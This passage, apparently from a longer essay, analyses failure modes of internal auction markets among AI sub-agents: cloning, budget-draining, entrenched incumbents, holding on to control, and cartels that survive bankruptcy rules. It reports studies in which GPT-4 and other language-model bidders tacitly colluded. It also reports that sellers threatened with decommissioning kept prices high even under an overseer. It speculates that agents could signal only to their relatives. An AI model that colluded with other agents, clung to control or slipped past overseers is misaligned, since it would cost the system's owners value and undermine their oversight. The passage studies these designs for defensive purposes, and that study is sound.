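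Whether a copy helps its owner depends on what is for sale. A copy is at best useless in a single second-price auction for the right to act. If S1 and its copy both bid 10 against a rival's 8, the winner pays 10 instead of 8. Chang and colleagues could therefore add clones to make bidding more competitive. Their clones compete because training rewards each one for its own profit, even when the two share a network. If the clones pooled their profits, they would do better if only one bid.

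A copy is more useful to a seller. Under the credit-conserving Vickrey rule, the seller of a state receives only 0.3 when the bids are 0.8 and 0.3, but a copy that bids 0.79 raises this to 0.79. Up to a point, this would even help the whole agent, because the price would be closer to the state's true value. But the seller has to guess how much the buyer will bid, and if the copy outbids the buyer, it wins a state that another sub-agent could have used better.

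The obvious defence is to let only the designer, or a part of the system that doesn't bid, create new sub-agents. Merging identical bidders would go too far, because they can represent separate objectives. In Shabadi and Mallik's cat-feeding robot, eight copies of one policy represent eight hungry cats. The designer has to check whether each bidder represents a separate objective, which may be hard if the bidders are language models with differently worded prompts.

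### Draining a rival's budget

When wealth limits bids, a sub-agent can gain by making a rival pay too much. Suppose the machine sells two turns in sequence, each in a second-price auction. S1 values each turn at 10 and has 10 to spend. S2 values only the second turn, at 6, and has 6 to spend. Rewards arrive after both auctions, so neither sub-agent can spend them on bids.

If both sub-agents bid honestly, S1 gets the first turn for nothing and the second for 6, and the total value is 20. But S2 can bid 6 for the first turn, even though it doesn't want it. S1 wins, pays 6 and has only 4 left. S2 then wins the second turn for 4 and nets 2, and the total value falls to 16. This is risky for S2 because it would win the unwanted first turn if S1 bid less than 6.

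Shahar Dobzinski, Ron Lavi and Noam Nisan studied deterministic auctions of several identical items that never pay bidders to take part. They showed that when budgets are private, no such auction can make honesty a dominant strategy and always reach an outcome that trade among the bidders couldn't improve, but that this is possible when budgets are public. The public-budget result is encouraging for internal auctions, because the machine can look up each sub-agent's balance. However, it applies to identical items that each have a fixed value to a bidder, while the value of control changes from state to state.

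A simpler defence is to give agents credit. If S1 could bid against its future rewards, S2 couldn't drain its budget. *Economy of Minds* allows something like this within a task, because its system checks for bankruptcy only when the task is over. But a reckless agent can also spend money it doesn't have until the task ends, and the system then has to replay the task.

### Rich incumbents and poor newcomers

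In the general market that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe, a sub-agent can't bid more than its wealth, which favours past winners. Suppose an old sub-agent with a wealth of 100 can turn a state into a reward of 15, and bids 15. A newcomer could turn the same state into a reward of 20, but it has only 5 to bid. The old sub-agent keeps winning, and the whole agent earns 5 less than it could each time.

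A starting allowance of 16 would let the newcomer prove itself, but every bad newcomer would get 16 too. Allowances also make copying profitable, because a sub-agent that could create ten copies with 16 each could collect up to 160 by having them overpay for states it sells. The Hayek machine prevented this by taking a newcomer's starting money from its parent.

*Economy of Minds* charges every agent the same rent, which hardly affects rich agents but can bankrupt a useful specialist whose skill is rarely needed. If the rent is 1 every ten tasks, a specialist that makes a profit of 15 once every 200 tasks pays 20 in rent for every 15 it earns.

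Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest, but did not test, charging the sub-agent in control a small fraction of its wealth as rent at each step. At 1% per step, a balance of 100 shrinks to 50 after 69 steps in control without income. This limits wealthy sub-agents but also distorts their bids. A sub-agent with a wealth of 100 pays 1 in rent for each step in control, so to break even it has to bid 1 less than the state is worth.

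The designer could also periodically reset all balances to the same level. That would end the advantage of past winners, but it would also erase the record of which sub-agents are useful. If the sub-agents knew when the next reset was coming, money would become worthless to them just before it, and one with a balance of 100 might as well bid all of it for a state worth 10. Resetting at random times would reduce this problem.

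There is little evidence on how often wealth keeps better newcomers out. In the chip-design task in *Economy of Minds*, one family of planning agents dominated the auctions for one of the computations, while a descendant of another family went bankrupt. But bids in that system don't depend on wealth, and every newcomer wins its first auction, so this result isn't evidence about markets that cap bids.

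### Holding on to control

A sub-agent in control can choose which state to sell next. Suppose it can move the robot to state P, where another sub-agent could earn 10, or to state Q, where it alone can act and would earn 8. If several sub-agents can use P equally well, they bid its price up to nearly 10, and the sub-agent in control does best to sell P. If only one other sub-agent can use P, that sub-agent may offer just 1. The sub-agent in control then prefers Q, and the whole agent earns 8 instead of 10.

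Researchers have observed milder versions of this. In Chang and colleagues' Duality environment, one specialist kept control forever when there were no clones. In the translation network of Gemp and colleagues, lone buyers bankrupted their suppliers. Even two possible buyers weren't always enough. At one point in the network, two translators could take over, but only one was useful for a given task, so the other had no reason to bid.

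The bidders in both experiments considered only their immediate profit. A sub-agent that plans ahead might plausibly seek out such positions or deliberately bankrupt its competitors, but these experiments don't show it. A language-model agent might also word its output so that it triggers only the wake-up prompts of its own relatives, though this hasn't been observed either. The one direct test for a monopoly, with the generalist in *Economy of Minds*, didn't produce one.

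A sub-agent can also refuse to sell control. In a Hayek machine, the owner of the world can outbid everyone else at no direct cost, because it pays itself. It gives up the best offer, which would deter an owner that cares only about money, but an advocate may care more about its own objective. If bids can't exceed wealth, charging rent to the sub-agent in control limits how long it can do this. At 1% of its wealth per step, an idle owner with 100 can hold off a rival with 50 for 69 steps. But a sub-agent that needs 69 steps to do something useful pays the same rent.

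More competition is a better defence where it is available. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, study auctions in which AI agents bid to answer a user's prompt. The price of anarchy is the value that the auction achieves in its worst equilibrium, as a share of the best possible value. For a first-price auction it can be as low as 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. If at least two bidders always value the prompt at a fraction α or more of the average top value, the guarantee rises to

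(1 − 1/e) + α/e

With α = 0.5, this is about 82%. If competition is less reliable, more competitors are needed. Suppose that, on at least 90% of prompts, a certain number of bidders reach 90% of the average top value. The guarantee stays at about 63% with two such bidders, but rises to about 74% with four and 84% with sixteen.

Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the operator of a market can create such competition by entering its own model as a bidder, which acts like a minimum price. In the example with P and Q, a house bidder that could earn 9 from P would push its price up to 9, and the sub-agent in control would sell P. But the designer has to build a bidder nearly as good as the specialists at every step where competition is lacking, and an agent with such a bidder might not need the specialists. The guarantee also covers only a single sale and assumes the bidders have reached an equilibrium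 and never bid more than their value.

### Learning to bid low

Bidders can settle on low bids without any agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) ran two Q-learning programs against each other in repeated auctions. The item was worth 1 to each program, and each chose among 19 bids from 0.05 to 0.95. Each program kept only a running estimate of what each bid was worth, with no record of what its rival had done. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran the experiment 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. The average price was 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions.

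Suppose both programs bid 0.2 in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and earns 0.4 on average. One then tries 0.25, wins every time and earns 0.75. The other starts to lose, experiments, and eventually also bids 0.25. Now each earns only 0.375 on average. Both still estimate a higher payoff for 0.2 from when they both bid it, so they tend to drift back to it.

In a first-price auction, a program that has jumped far above its rival also gains by lowering its bid to just above the rival's. In a second-price auction, the winner gains nothing by bidding lower, because its own bid doesn't affect what it pays. To test this explanation, Banchio and Skrzypacz added an artificial push towards lower bids, and the programs then settled on lower bids in second-price auctions too. They also started both kinds of auction at bids of 0.4, to check whether second-price bidders fail to discover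 low bids. The second-price bids climbed back to the top, while the first-price bids stayed low.

A low price does no harm to the whole agent in a single sale between two equally good sub-agents, but it can in a chain of sales, where each price is the previous winner's income. If the buyers at three consecutive steps each paid only 24% of what the state was worth to them, a final reward of 1 would bring the first seller about 0.014, and almost any cost would then bankrupt it.

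Banchio and Skrzypacz raised bids in first-price auctions to nearly the competitive level by giving each program the lowest bid that would have won. The program could then update its estimates for all 19 bids after every auction. If the rival bids 0.25, for example, the program now learns that 0.2 would have lost, and it stops drifting back to low bids. However, bidders with a memory could use the same information to detect and punish a rival that breaks a tacit agreement. Adding a third bidder also raised prices but didn't eliminate the low bids.

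It is unclear how far this result extends to other learning methods. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) describes it as evidence about specific implementations of identical Q-learning bidders. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) adds that the bidding systems on large advertising platforms mostly solve the different problem of spreading a budget over many auctions. Sub-agents with limited wealth also face that problem.

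### Language models as bidders

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the first-price experiment with two GPT-4 bidders that had equal values. There were 24 runs of 300 auctions each. The bidders could see the last 100 auctions, and wrote plans and insights for their own later use. The result depended on one sentence in the prompt:

- When the prompt pointed out that lower bids bring higher profits, each bidder earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value. Since the two profits add up to 23%, the average price was about 77% of the value.
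- When the prompt pointed out that higher bids win more often, each bidder earned only 0.6%, so the price was close to the full value.

These bidders bid low even though they knew what bid would have won, so the remedy that worked for Q-learning failed here. The data are from March 2024, but newer models show a similar tendency in a related game where two sellers set prices. In February 2026, GPT-5.2 charged 1.79 on average, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

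Low bids alone don't prove collusion. Suppose a language model bids 85% of its value under any payment rule. With three bidders and evenly spread values, the equilibrium bid is two thirds of the value in a first-price auction and the full value in a second-price auction. The model would therefore bid too much in the first-price auction and too little in the second-price auction, without any collusion.

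*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would react to one another, so prices can't prove it. If one member of a cartel started competing, the others would respond by making it unprofitable. A designer can test for this by forcing one sub-agent to bid higher for a while and watching how the others respond. If they retaliate, the designer has to break up the group, but if they don't, better information or training may be enough to raise the bids.

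Communication and pressure may also matter. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) simulated a metals market with five buyers and five sellers over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so they took 90 as the competitive price. Sellers could message one another in some sessions. In some of these, an overseer read the messages and could cut them to five characters, and the prompt warned sellers they could lose their licences. In others, a message from the chief executive threatened to decommission sellers that didn't keep up their profit margins.

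| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No messages | 87.71 | 86.18 to 89.69 |
| Messages | 90.52 | 88.06 to 92.87 |
| Messages and overseer | 86.24 | 85.15 to 87.30 |
| Messages and threat | 96.26 | 95.84 to 96.60 |
| Messages, overseer and threat | 96.16 | 95.65 to 96.55 |

The first two intervals overlap, so the effect of messages on price is uncertain. Adding an overseer alone lowered prices, but it made no difference once the sellers were under threat. This is a concern for economies that remove poor sub-agents, because all of their members are under a similar threat. But a higher price adds little profit if the seller makes fewer sales, and the pressured sellers didn't clearly earn more. Their average total profit was 378, compared with 451 without the threat, and the intervals overlap widely.

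The number and variety of bidders also seem to matter. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding sellers reduced collusion between language models, though not steadily, and in which collusion broke down when the models faced Q-learning agents. In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026), learning bidders kept prices above the competitive level mainly when the power network's limits were binding. Such limits can leave few suppliers able to serve an area, like a state that only one or two sub-agents can use.

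Telling language models not to collude is a weak defence. *Sticky Collusion* mentions an experiment in which a rule in the prompt was unreliable but an enforced rule worked. It also cites work showing that a single participant can break algorithmic collusion if its learning method ensures that it does about as well in the long run as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Such a participant would be easy to add to an internal auction, but only if it has the skill to use the state it buys.

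### Which cartels go bankrupt

In *Economy of Minds*, the main protection against bad bidders is bankruptcy. An appendix proves that this works against a lone overbidder. If, in every situation that keeps recurring, an agent bids at least a fixed amount more than it can expect to earn, it loses money on average with each win and is certain to go bankrupt eventually. If it stops winning, the rent bankrupts it. But bankruptcy can be slow, since an agent with a balance of 100 that overbids by 2 lasts for about 50 wins.

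A group is harder to remove because payments between its members cancel out. Before rent, the group's total wealth changes by

rewards collected + payments from outsiders − payments to outsiders and the house

Colluding agents all go bankrupt if every subset of them that might survive loses money on average. If some subset at least breaks even, it can persist and may even become a monopoly. The paper proves the first claim but reports no experiment with colluding agents.

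Suppose agents A and B belong to such a cartel. A buys a state from an outsider for 20 and improves it. Another outsider, D, could turn the improved state into a reward of 35, so D bids up to 35. B can get only 21 from it but bids 40 and wins.

| | A | B | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pays an outsider | −20 | | −20 |
| B pays A | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| Reward | | +21 | +21 |
| A gives money back to B | −19.5 | +19.5 | 0 |
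| Total | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

The whole agent gets 21 instead of 35 every time, yet both members make a profit. They would earn more by selling to D, but bankruptcy only removes agents that lose money. The rule that lets newcomers outbid everyone makes this worse, because a newcomer as good as D would have to enter with a bid just above 40 and would lose about 5 on every win.

The cartel depends on A's gift. Without it, B loses 19 per task and would use up a balance of 50 on the third task. A designer could therefore ban transfers outside the auction, but this would also rule out arrangements like the Hayek machine's, in which children share their profits with their parents. If bids can vary and the partners have the same skills, they don't need gifts, because they can take turns overpaying.

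Competition for A's position is a better defence. An outsider with A's skill could buy the first state for slightly more than 20 and sell the improved one to B for 40. The money B loses would then go to the outsider instead of staying in the cartel.

The wrong agents can also go bankrupt. Suppose two agents could each earn 35 from a state but both bid only 5. The winner keeps 30, while the agent that supplied the state, which has costs of 10, loses 5 on every sale and goes bankrupt. The newcomer rule helps here because an outsider can enter with a bid just above 5, make a profit of almost 30, and start to drive the price up. This works only while newcomers keep arriving. After training, *Economy of Minds* freezes the population and switches off payments, births and bankruptcies, so any cartel that survives training stays in place.
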